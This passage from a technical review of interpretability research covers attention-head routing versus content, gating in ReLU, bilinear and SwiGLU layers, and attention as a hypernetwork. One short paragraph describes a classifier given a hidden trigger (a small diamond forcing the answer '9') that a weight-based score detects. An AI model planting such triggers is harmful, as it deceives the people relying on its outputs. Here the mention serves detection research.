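$$\ell_h = a_s\, a_t\,\big(f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s\big)\, A^h$$

Here $A^h$ is the head's attention weight from $t$'s position to $s$'s. The formula requires features at every layer. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. With this change, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

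The loading contains the OV circuit, so an analyst uses content to find the heads that matter before examining their routing. Even this method can't start from routing alone.

### What made the heads attend

In the "Aunt Sally" case, a small set of heads carries the edge from "Sally" to the final token. Their QK attributions combine two rules, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token only inside those heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. The name was still available to copy, and the intervention did not change the OV circuits.

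Kamath and colleagues suspect it took so many heads because when one head stops attending, a later head starts to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. The "Sally" token also had to acquire the information that it named an aunt, which another set of heads supplied. Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with "title preceding name" features on the key side.

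*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that the features with important effects through the OV circuit are not necessarily the ones that determine the attention score. In the "Aunt Sally" case, for example, one feature of the token made the heads attend to it and another supplied the answer, so tracing the feature that supplied the answer does not reveal why the heads attended to the token.

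In the antonym case, Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand". The old graph showed "small" features feeding "large" features, but not why the model reversed the meaning. The heads on that edge respond to "opposite" features on the query side. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited those features, the model predicted French synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

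This case only partly supports the routing view. The "opposite" features determine whether the heads act, but something still has to turn "small" into "large". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) analyses the reverse example, the opposite of "large", in a model trained to use fewer attention connections. There, the value and output weights of a small set of heads transform the "large" features into "small" ones. We could use the QK circuit alone to predict when to expect an antonym, but not to explain how the model finds it.

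The multiple-choice example is a question about when World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The old graph connected the "B" in the list to the "B" in the output, and it would look much the same for a wrong answer. QK attributions show that some heads tend to read from tokens with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and injected them into A or C, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

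The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question, though error terms hide the rest of their inputs. Earlier layers mark option B as correct before the heads select it. The QK attributions don't explain how the model recalls the date, which is arguably the hardest part of the task.

The best support for this view comes from asking Haiku about the colour of a banana. It answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to features on the "banana" token. The answers differ because different attention heads carry these features, not because of differences between the two sets of features. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath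 and colleagues turned down a "yellow" feature and turned up a "red" one in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No".

The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. The comparison seems to take place inside the QK circuit, so freezing the attention patterns would also freeze the comparison. The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again without clear signs that the model first computes the sum.

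These studies examine single prompts in one proprietary model and don't report success rates over many examples. They show that the crux can lie in the attention pattern, but not how often it does.

Selection also doesn't always belong to a particular head. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any one input. In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads. One query piece, active on some forms of "to be", interacts with two key pieces, and the pair it forms with one of them detects "it" followed by such a verb. An analyst who lists QK attributions head by head could easily miss a rule like this, because each head holds only part of it.

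### Scores are not yet patterns

A QK attribution explains a position's attention score, but after softmax, the position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a head gives one position a score of 4. If the only other position scores 3, the first gets 73% of the attention. If the other scores 6, the first gets 12%, even though its QK attributions are the same.

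Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method lists attributions at every position, including negative ones, but the analyst has to find the important competitors by hand. A large term in an attention score may also have no effect on the attention pattern. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* splits each vector into an average part and a part specific to the token, which divides every score into four terms. Two of these depend on the average key, so they add the same amount to every position's score, and softmax cancels them.

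In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) analyze the attention weight itself. They split each earlier component's output along the directions that a head's QK matrix responds to, and call each piece a signal. They estimate how much each signal contributes to the weight after softmax, taking all competing positions into account. They then remove signals, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for each upstream head produces a circuit.

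They compare their method with an earlier one that used a linear stand-in for softmax. For sentences in which the model must name the recipient of an action, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Across tasks and models, the new circuits had 38 to 93% fewer components. Part of this reduction comes from a second change, a finer definition of the signals, so the softmax change doesn't account for all of it.

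Two further results favour the routing view. When Franco and colleagues ran the recipient task in several languages, the model reused the same components, but the signals that directed the heads' attention were often specific to one language. In GPT-2, the signals also depended on the order of the names. Neither difference would appear in a list of active heads.

The signals are only partly readable. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often for text that strongly activated the signal than for random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model has the lowest share, which is discouraging if most of what needs explaining is in the signals.

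### Gates in a one-layer ReLU network

The GaLU units of Fiat and colleagues keep their separate gate vectors $u_j$ at random starting values. With one hidden layer, a network of them computes

$$y = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[u_j \cdot x > 0]\,(w_j \cdot x)$$

Since the $u_j$ never change, only the linear weights are learned, so this is a linear regression. Its inputs are copies of $x$, one per neuron, each set to zero when that neuron's gate is closed.

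Networks with random gates do surprisingly well, which counts against the idea that gates hold most of what a network learns. Fiat and colleagues compared these networks, called GaLU networks, with ReLU networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing), and found ReLU only slightly ahead. To memorise random labels with too few neurons to fit them all, a GaLU network needed twice as many neurons to match a ReLU network. They conclude that, in this setting, training matters for the linear weights and random gates provide enough flexibility.

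They don't claim that the two kinds of network are equivalent, and they studied only a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, each gate responds to what earlier layers have computed, so adjusting the gate during training can help more.

### Paths through a deeper network

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separated gates from weights in ReLU networks of any depth. Their method is to multiply the whole network out. A small example has two inputs, a first hidden layer with neurons A and B, and a second with neurons C and D:

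- A's pre-activation is $x_1 - x_2$ and B's is $x_1 + x_2$.
- C's pre-activation is $A + B$ and D's is $A - B$.
- The output is $y = 2C + 3D$.

Write $g_A$ for A's 0/1 gate, and likewise for the others. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$y = g_A g_C(2x_1 - 2x_2) + g_B g_C(2x_1 + 2x_2) + g_A g_D(3x_1 - 3x_2) + g_B g_D(-3x_1 - 3x_2)$$

Each path through the hidden layers has one term, which counts only if both gates on the path are open. For the input $(3, 1)$, gates A, B and C are open and D is closed. For $(2, -3)$, A, C and D are open and B is closed.

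| Route | Linear function | At (3, 1) | At (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | $2x_1 - 2x_2$ | 4 | 10 |
| B then C | $2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 8 | closed |
| A then D | $3x_1 - 3x_2$ | closed | 15 |
| B then D | $-3x_1 - 3x_2$ | closed | closed |
| Output | | 12 | 25 |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh go one step further and split each route by the input where it starts, which makes eight paths here. The *path value* $v_p$ is the product of the weights along path $p$, and is the same for every input. The *path feature* $\phi_p(x)$ is the starting input multiplied by all the gates on the path. The path from $x_1$ through A and C has value $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$. At $(3, 1)$ its feature is $3 \times 1 \times 1 = 3$, so it contributes 6. The output is the sum over all paths, which is an inner product:

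$$y(x) = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\, v_p = \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

All the dependence on the input is now in $\phi$, and $v$ is a fixed list of numbers.

In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) interpret the same sum as a mixture of experts. Each row of the table is an expert that computes a linear function, and the product of its gates is a router that turns the expert on or off. The identity holds for any ReLU network of this kind, but these experts are much less independent than those in a mixture-of-experts layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained one MNIST network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, which has about 268 million experts for each output but only about 150,000 weights. Training therefore can't adjust one expert without changing many others.

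The path form also measures how similar two inputs are, using the inner product of their path features. This equals the inner product of the inputs multiplied by the number of routes open for both. In the example, $(3, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$ have an inner product of 3 and share one open route, A then C, so their similarity is 3. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that if the gates are fixed and the weights start at independent random values, then in the limit of infinite width this similarity, up to a constant, governs how the weights train. What such a network can learn depends on the inputs and the gates, but not on anything else about the network that set the gates. This result is the theoretical case for prioritizing gates, but real networks have finite width and their gates change during training.

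### Training new weights behind old gates

To see how much real networks learn in their gates, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built a *deep gated network* from two networks of identical shape. The feature network is an ordinary ReLU network that processes the image and determines which gates are open. The value network has its own weights but uses the feature network's gates instead of its own. The experimenter can fix the gates at random, or take them from a fully trained network, and then train a value network from random weights.

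The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. SGD and Adam are training algorithms. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary ReLU network was closed by trained gates.

| Network | Random gates | Trained gates | Ordinary ReLU | Gap closed |
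|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with pooling, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with pooling, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

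They also took gates from six points in a 60-epoch training run of the network with pooling (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A fresh value network reached 72% accuracy with gates from epoch 10, and accuracy rose with each later set of gates, to 79.43% at epoch 60. The infinitely wide version of this architecture, in which the gates barely change during training, scores 77.43%. Accuracy is below that figure with random or early gates and above it with late gates, so learning in the gates seems to explain why the finite network does better.

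Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude from these results that almost all the useful information in a trained network is in its gates. The figures for the network with pooling support this, at least for the gains from learned gates. "Almost all" is too strong for the other networks, and in one case trained gates closed only half the gap.

The conclusion also doesn't account for how well random gates perform. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random gates, the network with pooling reaches 67% by learning weights alone, and trained gates add about 12 points. On MNIST, trained gates add less than 2. Learning in the weights therefore accounts for most of the accuracy above chance, and learning in the gates accounts for most of what remains. Comparing trained gates with random ones is the right way to measure what gate learning adds, but it can't establish where all the learned information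 is.

The fresh value network trains on the full set of labelled images, so its accuracy measures how useful the gates are to a network that can still learn. Lakshminarayanan and Singh did not try the reverse, which would be to keep the trained path values and learn new gates. If that worked equally well, then by the same reasoning, almost all the information would be in the weights.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh also trained both networks together from random starting points, using softened gates so that gradients could reach the feature network. With Adam, this reached 98.22% on MNIST and 77.12% on CIFAR-10 with pooling. In a test on MNIST, the gates and the values made contributions of similar size to how the network learns. They suggest that the two are therefore perhaps equally important for good performance, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim.

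### The gates are computed by learned weights

Even if the gates hold nearly everything, explaining a gate requires explaining both the gates and the signals of the layer before it. In the small network above, D's gate is open when $A - B$ is positive, and A and B are the outputs of the first layer. In a deeper network, this dependence continues back to the input. The trained gates in the experiment came from a complete trained ReLU network, so "the information is in the gates" describes where a second network can get the information, but doesn't make the first network easier to understand.

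Lorik and colleagues make a similar objection to their own mixture of experts. The experts are linear and therefore simple, but the router's formula still contains the ReLU network. The set of inputs for which a path is open can also be oddly shaped. In one small network they construct, a path is open for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, but closed between those intervals. In another, a tiny change to one parameter shrinks a path's region from half the plane to a quarter of it.

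In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) tried to stop the regress by removing the ReLUs from the feature network. Each gate then depends on the sign of a linear function of the image, so it is open on one side of a flat boundary. The result, which they call a deep linearly gated network, kept at least 83.78% of the original network's accuracy across two standard image architectures and two datasets.

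In the same work, they replaced the value network's image input with a constant 1, so it received information about the image only through its gates. Accuracy on a small convolutional network did not fall significantly, whether the gates were computed with ReLUs or linearly. Shuffling which layer received which set of gates made no significant difference either. The constant-input result is better evidence for the routing view than the accuracies with trained gates, because it shows that open and closed gates can carry all the information the network needs about an image. However, it shows this only for networks trained with a constant input, and an ordinary ReLU network does pass the image through its weights.

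Lorik and colleagues watched linear gates form on a toy problem. The inputs lay on a circle, and the target varied slowly on one half and quickly on the other. Early in training, well before the network fitted the data, many more paths opened on the slow half than on the fast half. Training took more than 2,000 epochs with the gates fixed at random, compared with about 200 when the gates could learn.

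Networks with linear gates are somewhat less accurate on harder problems. Lorik and colleagues report that a 110-layer residual network with linear gates reaches 89% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94% and 73% for ReLU. Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that gates from a ReLU feature network lose only about 3 points, so making the gates linear accounts for much of the loss. They leave open whether the ReLUs that compute the gates would be any simpler to understand than the original network.

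## The case that gate and value are one object

Explaining the gates requires knowing which factor is the gate. In a bilinear layer, where each neuron computes $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$, the layer's behaviour doesn't determine this. Swapping the gate weights $w$ with the value weights $v$ in any neuron, or doubling one and halving the other, leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Researchers who treat gate and value as one object try to explain their product rather than each factor separately. Their argument is exact for bilinear layers, where swapping the gate and value leaves the product unchanged. It is weaker for SwiGLU layers, because the sigmoid depends only on the gate, and for attention, which has no comparable swap.

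### A neuron as a quadratic form

Multiplying out a bilinear neuron gives a sum over pairs of inputs:

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

The pair $x_1 x_2$ turns up twice, once with coefficient $w_1 v_2$ and once with $w_2 v_1$, and only the total affects the output. We can therefore average the matrix with its transpose and lose nothing:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w v^\top + v w^\top\right)$$

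$x^\top S x$ is a *quadratic form*. Swapping $w$ and $v$ doesn't change $S$, and neither does multiplying one of them by a number and dividing the other by the same number.

Take $w = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 0)$. Then

$$w v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v w^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $x = (1, 1)$, both factors are 3, so the neuron gives 9. The quadratic form at this input is the sum of the entries of $S$, which is also 9. The rescaled pair $w = (2, 4)$ and $v = (1.5, 0)$ has the same $S$ and gives 6 × 1.5 = 9.

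For a single neuron this isn't very radical, because $S$ still determines the two directions and loses only their order and scale. For a whole layer, the function may not determine even the directions. Suppose two neurons compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and write to the same output vector. Two neurons that compute $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ and write to that vector have the same combined effect, though their weight vectors point in different directions from those of the first pair. An account of the first pair's gates would therefore describe something that the layer's function doesn't require.

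In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when these symmetric matrices, combined over all the neurons, agree. They used this fact to build a similarity score that needs only the weights. In one test, they trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but their score detected it and traced it to the class "9".

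### Reading a layer from its weights

The main method for analysing the product comes from Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. Choose a direction $u$ in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. Neuron $k$ matters to the extent that its output vector points along $u$, so add up the neurons' matrices with those weights:

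$$Q_u = \sum_k (u \cdot w_{\text{out},k})\, S_k$$

The layer's output along $u$ is then $x^\top Q_u x$. Stacking the matrices for all output coordinates gives a three-dimensional array, or *third-order tensor*, that describes the whole layer. It has one index for the output and two for the input, and none for neurons or branches.

Each $Q_u$ is symmetric, so it splits into eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to one another:

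$$x^\top Q_u x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. There are no cross terms between patterns, so an analyst can keep the few with the largest eigenvalues and drop the rest. The matrix $S$ above has eigenvalues of about 4.85 and −1.85, which contribute 9.20 and −0.20 at $x = (1,1)$. One eigenvector points halfway between $w$ and $v$ and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither is the gate direction or the value direction.

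Pearce and colleagues first tried this on image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom curve. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When they retrained the model from scratch, the top eigenvectors were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

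They also used the eigenvectors to build masks that, when added to an image, made the classifier misread it as a chosen digit. Building the masks required no training and no runs of the model. The masks worked considerably better than copies with shuffled pixels, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions and don't merely look like digits.

Language models are harder to analyze because nobody knows in advance which output directions to examine. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a feature that helps the model predict a positive word after a negation such as "not". Its matrix works like an AND gate. The entries that pair negation features with features for upcoming negative words are large, and neither group has almost any large entries on its own. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66,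 are much larger in magnitude than the rest, and an estimate using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

Because the matrix is symmetric, it can't assign negation to one branch and sentiment to the other, and the explanation doesn't seem to depend on such an assignment. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested features more broadly in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active.

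That figure depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but only lowered its reconstruction error from 0.17 to 0.15. An analyst who had stopped early would have concluded that the features were not simple. So although the eigenvectors are computed from the weights, the features they describe are still learned from data. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an eigenvector may not represent a single concept.

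### What bilinear layers cost

This argument would matter little if bilinear layers performed badly. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, they performed slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison, including ReGLU (a gated MLP with a ReLU on its gate), in models of about 30 million parameters. The table gives the final prediction loss, where lower is better.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
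|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained models of about 500 million parameters to a fixed loss and found SwiGLU and bilinear MLPs "basically the same". SwiGLU needed 6% less data, but the bilinear model ran fast enough to make up for it. Riggs also replaced softmax attention with the product of two unnormalised attention patterns, which makes most of the model a polynomial. This version needed about 4% more data. Allowing for various caveats, Riggs estimates that it is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. In smaller models the polynomial versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax.

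These models are far smaller than the ones people use, and they were designed to be bilinear. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead applies quadratic forms to the activations of language models. Its autoencoders repeatedly found the same subspaces of the input, but the individual directions within them varied. We would expect this if the subspaces are real and the choice of directions within them is partly a matter of convention. However, this result is about activations and provides little information about the gates that produced them.

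### SwiGLU as a sigmoid times a bilinear neuron

Since $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, a SwiGLU neuron with gate weights $w$ and value weights $v$ computes

$$\text{Swish}(w \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)\; x^\top S x$$

Apart from its sigmoid factor, a Swish-gated neuron is a bilinear neuron, which is symmetric in its two branches. Swapping the branches therefore changes only the sigmoid's input. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, states more generally that a gated neuron is unchanged by the swap only if its gate function divided by its input is constant, which makes the gate linear. For Swish, that ratio is the sigmoid, which is not constant.

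It's tempting to conclude that SwiGLU is nearly symmetric. The example neuron, with $w = (1,2)$ and $v = (3,0)$, suggests otherwise:

| Neuron | $x = (1, 2)$ | $x = (-1, 2)$ | $x = (-1, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 15 | −9 | 15 |
| SwiGLU, $w$ as gate | 14.90 | −8.57 | 0.10 |
| SwiGLU, $v$ as gate | 14.29 | −0.43 | 0.71 |
| SwiGLU, $2w$ as gate and $v/2$ as value | 15.00 | −8.98 | 0.00 |

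When both projections are positive, swapping the branches hardly changes the output. At $(-1, 2)$, where the signs differ, it nearly turns the neuron off. The last column also shows that a bilinear neuron gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, because it is quadratic, while SwiGLU passes one and suppresses the other. Pearce and colleagues note that biases can add a linear part to a bilinear layer, but report that omitting them did no harm in their realistic tasks.

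Rescaling also works differently in SwiGLU. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that one can still multiply the value weights by a number and divide the output weights by it without changing the layer's output, because the neuron is linear in its value branch. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) also shows. Doubling them makes the sigmoid steeper, so their size affects what the neuron computes, whereas the size of the value weights matters only relative to the size of the output vector. With a ReLU gate, according to Breslow, positive rescaling between gate and value preserves the function, but swapping them does not.

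The sigmoid does identify the gate, and Pearce and colleagues have some evidence on whether models need it. They added a parameter $\beta$ to the gate, making it $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$. The layer is ordinary SwiGLU at $\beta = 1$ and bilinear at $\beta = 0$, where the sigmoid is always one half. Starting from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, they lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of training, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same text with $\beta$ fixed, and the gap was still shrinking.

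That's a small penalty for removing a nonlinearity the model had used throughout its original training on 3 trillion tokens. But the weights could adjust as $\beta$ fell, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to do without the sigmoid. Setting $\beta$ to zero without retraining would be a better test of how much the original model relied on it.

### No swap between QK and OV

The symmetry argument doesn't carry over to attention. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) worked out which changes to the weights of a multi-head attention layer leave its function unchanged. One can reorder the heads. Within a head, one can apply an invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys, or do the same with the values and the output weights. If the matrices have full rank and no two heads share a QK matrix, these are the only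 such changes.

None of these changes moves anything between the QK circuit and the OV circuit, so the layer's function determines both circuits for each head, up to the order of the heads. Calling one of them routing is therefore not an arbitrary choice of label, as it would be for a bilinear neuron. The proof is for the textbook form of attention, so it doesn't directly cover designs that share weights between keys and values.

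Gate and value are better compared to query and key. Breslow starts from the picture of an MLP as a memory and gives each neuron its own query and key, both computed from the current token, which produces the gated MLP. The product of the query and key sets how strongly the neuron writes its output vector. On this reading, gate and value together correspond to the QK circuit, and the output vector is the content. Interpretability researchers already study queries and keys as a pair, so by analogy they should study gates and values together too. Breslow presents this as a way of looking at the layer and makes no predictions from it, but it does suggest that comparing the value branch to the OV circuit was a mistake.

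### Do heads learn where and what together?

Two circuits can be mathematically distinct and still be learned as a unit. A head might attend to a certain kind of token only in order to move a certain kind of information. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an update they ask readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

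Their tool was the *multi-token transcoder*. It reads the residual stream at every position of a text and predicts the output of an attention layer in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the vector at each source position into feature activations, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature has a fixed list of weights, one per head, that blends the layer's real attention patterns into a pattern for that feature. The transcoder uses this pattern to move the feature's activation to other positions.
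3. A decoder turns what arrives at each position into a prediction.

A feature of this kind pairs a piece of information with a way of moving it, and the two are learned together. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoders use the model's own attention patterns, so they can't be used to explain how those patterns form.

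If routing and content are coupled, features learned together with their movement should beat features learned without it. Jermyn and colleagues were not sure how best to make this comparison and tried two baselines.

In the first, they took ordinary sparse autoencoder features and, for each text, followed the single head that moved the feature most. The transcoder features looked only slightly cleaner. The comparison wasn't quite even. Having only one head per text put the autoencoder features at a disadvantage, but being able to use a different head for each text gave them an advantage.

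The second baseline was an autoencoder and a transcoder decoder trained side by side. Only the autoencoder's objective could shape the features, and the decoder had to move each feature through a single head. Compared with a regular transcoder under the same one-head limit, the baseline had features that were much harder to interpret, and many of them attended broadly or mixed several meanings. The baseline's error was somewhat lower than the regular transcoder's when very few features were active at once, and comparable or substantially higher everywhere else.

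Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two conditions are "likely coupled" and recommend methods that study them jointly. Their evidence is preliminary, and even if it holds up, it does not fully support that recommendation. The baseline, an ordinary autoencoder, has to represent everything at a position, including information that no head ever moves. It might have done worse only because it used features for that information, which would show that heads are selective about content but not that each kind of content has its own routing.

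Jermyn and colleagues also found evidence for the opposite view. Features for *induction*, in which a model continues a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence, often had nearly identical head weights even though they moved different information. Grouping all the features by head weights produced group sizes that followed a smooth power law, with no sign of a separate class of features that each had its own route.

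*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds joint units more directly, by replacing each attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each head's OV circuit reads one direction and writes one direction, and each head shares a QK circuit with a group of others. On the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B together identified the first number and three others the second. For instance, one head responded to numbers from 27 to 43, and another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6. A language model's explanations of such heads in a smaller model scored about as well as its explanations of sparse autoencoder features.

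About a quarter of the units were spread over several of the original heads, so one head's attention pattern may reflect parts of several computations. But the units do not have fully separate routing, because they share QK circuits. Shrinking these circuits hurt performance, so He et al. kept them at full size and saved parameters by having each group of units share one, with 64 units per group in the smaller model. Units in a group often did related jobs, but some groups had no clear theme. The sharing shows that one routing rule can serve many kinds of content without making the units unreadable, but because it was a design choice, it doesn't show how the original model organises itself.

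### Attention weights as a code for an operation

A more ambitious version of the joint view comes from looking at all the heads in a layer at once. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, rearrange the attention formula so that the sum over heads comes first:

$$\text{output at } i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\Big)\, x_j$$

The bracket is a single matrix that the layer applies to token $j$ when computing the output for token $i$. It is a mixture of the content matrices, which are the same for every pair of tokens, in proportions set by the attention weights. Schug and colleagues argue that multi-head attention is therefore a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network.

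Suppose one head doubles what it reads and another reverses its sign. If their attention weights on a token are 0.5 and 0.1, together they multiply the token's information by 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.5, they multiply it by 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The total attention to the token is 0.6 both times, but the layer adds the information in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The "Yes" and "No" heads that Kamath and colleagues found in the banana example work the same way, since the answer depended on which heads read the token and not on where they read from.

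Schug and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a logical function from examples and apply it to a new case. They recorded how strongly each head at the final token attended to that same token, which gives one number per head. Because all the numbers measure attention to the same token, differences between them can't reflect a choice of which token to read. A simple classifier could predict from these numbers which terms made up the function, even for combinations of terms absent from the transformers' training data.

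They repeated this with a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, the intelligence test in which people complete a grid by working out its rules. Each puzzle combined four rules from a set of eight, and the test puzzles used combinations left out of training. Large enough transformers trained on enough data solved about 80% of the test puzzles. The attention weights in the last layer clustered by rule, and in one variant of the model the codes for addition and subtraction were very similar.

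A classifier that can predict a rule from the attention weights doesn't prove that the model uses those weights to carry out the rule. Schug and colleagues therefore cut the number of heads to one, which left no heads to mix, and accuracy on new combinations fell noticeably. But a single head can also read from only one set of positions at a time, which may explain the drop instead. They then strengthened the supposed mechanism by adding a nonlinearity to the matrix that the attention weights assemble and normalising the weights across heads. This helped most with small models and limited data. In a 50-million-parameter language model, it brought attention without softmax close to the performance of softmax attention.

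All of these models were small and trained from scratch for the experiments. Schug and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models have a similar code. They also cite earlier work that removed all but one head from some layers of trained models with little loss in performance, which fits poorly with the idea that layers compute by mixing heads. *HyperMLP* goes further and treats a single attention head as a small MLP whose weights come from the text so far and whose hidden layer is the list of attention scores.

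### Coupled parts can have separate descriptions

Researchers who separate routing from content can accept nearly all of the evidence on attention. A head may learn to fetch certain information from certain places, so where it attends can help predict what it fetches. These are still different facts, just as a parcel's address is a good guide to its contents when bakeries order flour and hospitals order bandages, but a courier needs only the address. An analyst can therefore describe the places first and the information second.

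The hypernetwork formula fits this reply rather well. The code comes from the QK circuits and the matrices from the OV circuits, so an analyst could catalogue the matrices and then ask what sets the code. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B are a worked example. Jermyn and colleagues argue for joint study, but they then name the formation of attention patterns as the core remaining problem and turn to a method that decomposes only the QK circuit, as QK attributions also do.

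Bushnaq and colleagues provide some further support. Their method splits each weight matrix separately, so a piece of the query weights and a piece of the value weights start out unconnected. An optional later step joins pieces from different matrices into larger components, but they rarely used it because the pieces usually made sense alone. In their "to be" example, the two key pieces that interact with the query piece have mostly overlapping functions and similar OV circuits. They found this coupling between routing and content by describing the two separately and comparing them.

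The reply is less convincing for gated MLPs. A bilinear layer can be written in many equivalent ways, and a separate account of the gates describes only one of them. In SwiGLU, the sigmoid identifies one projection as the gate, so a separate account is possible, but it covers only which inputs open a neuron. The neuron's output also depends on the size of the gate projection and on the sign and size of the value projection, and an analyst needs the product to get these.

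## How well attribution works when gates are held constant

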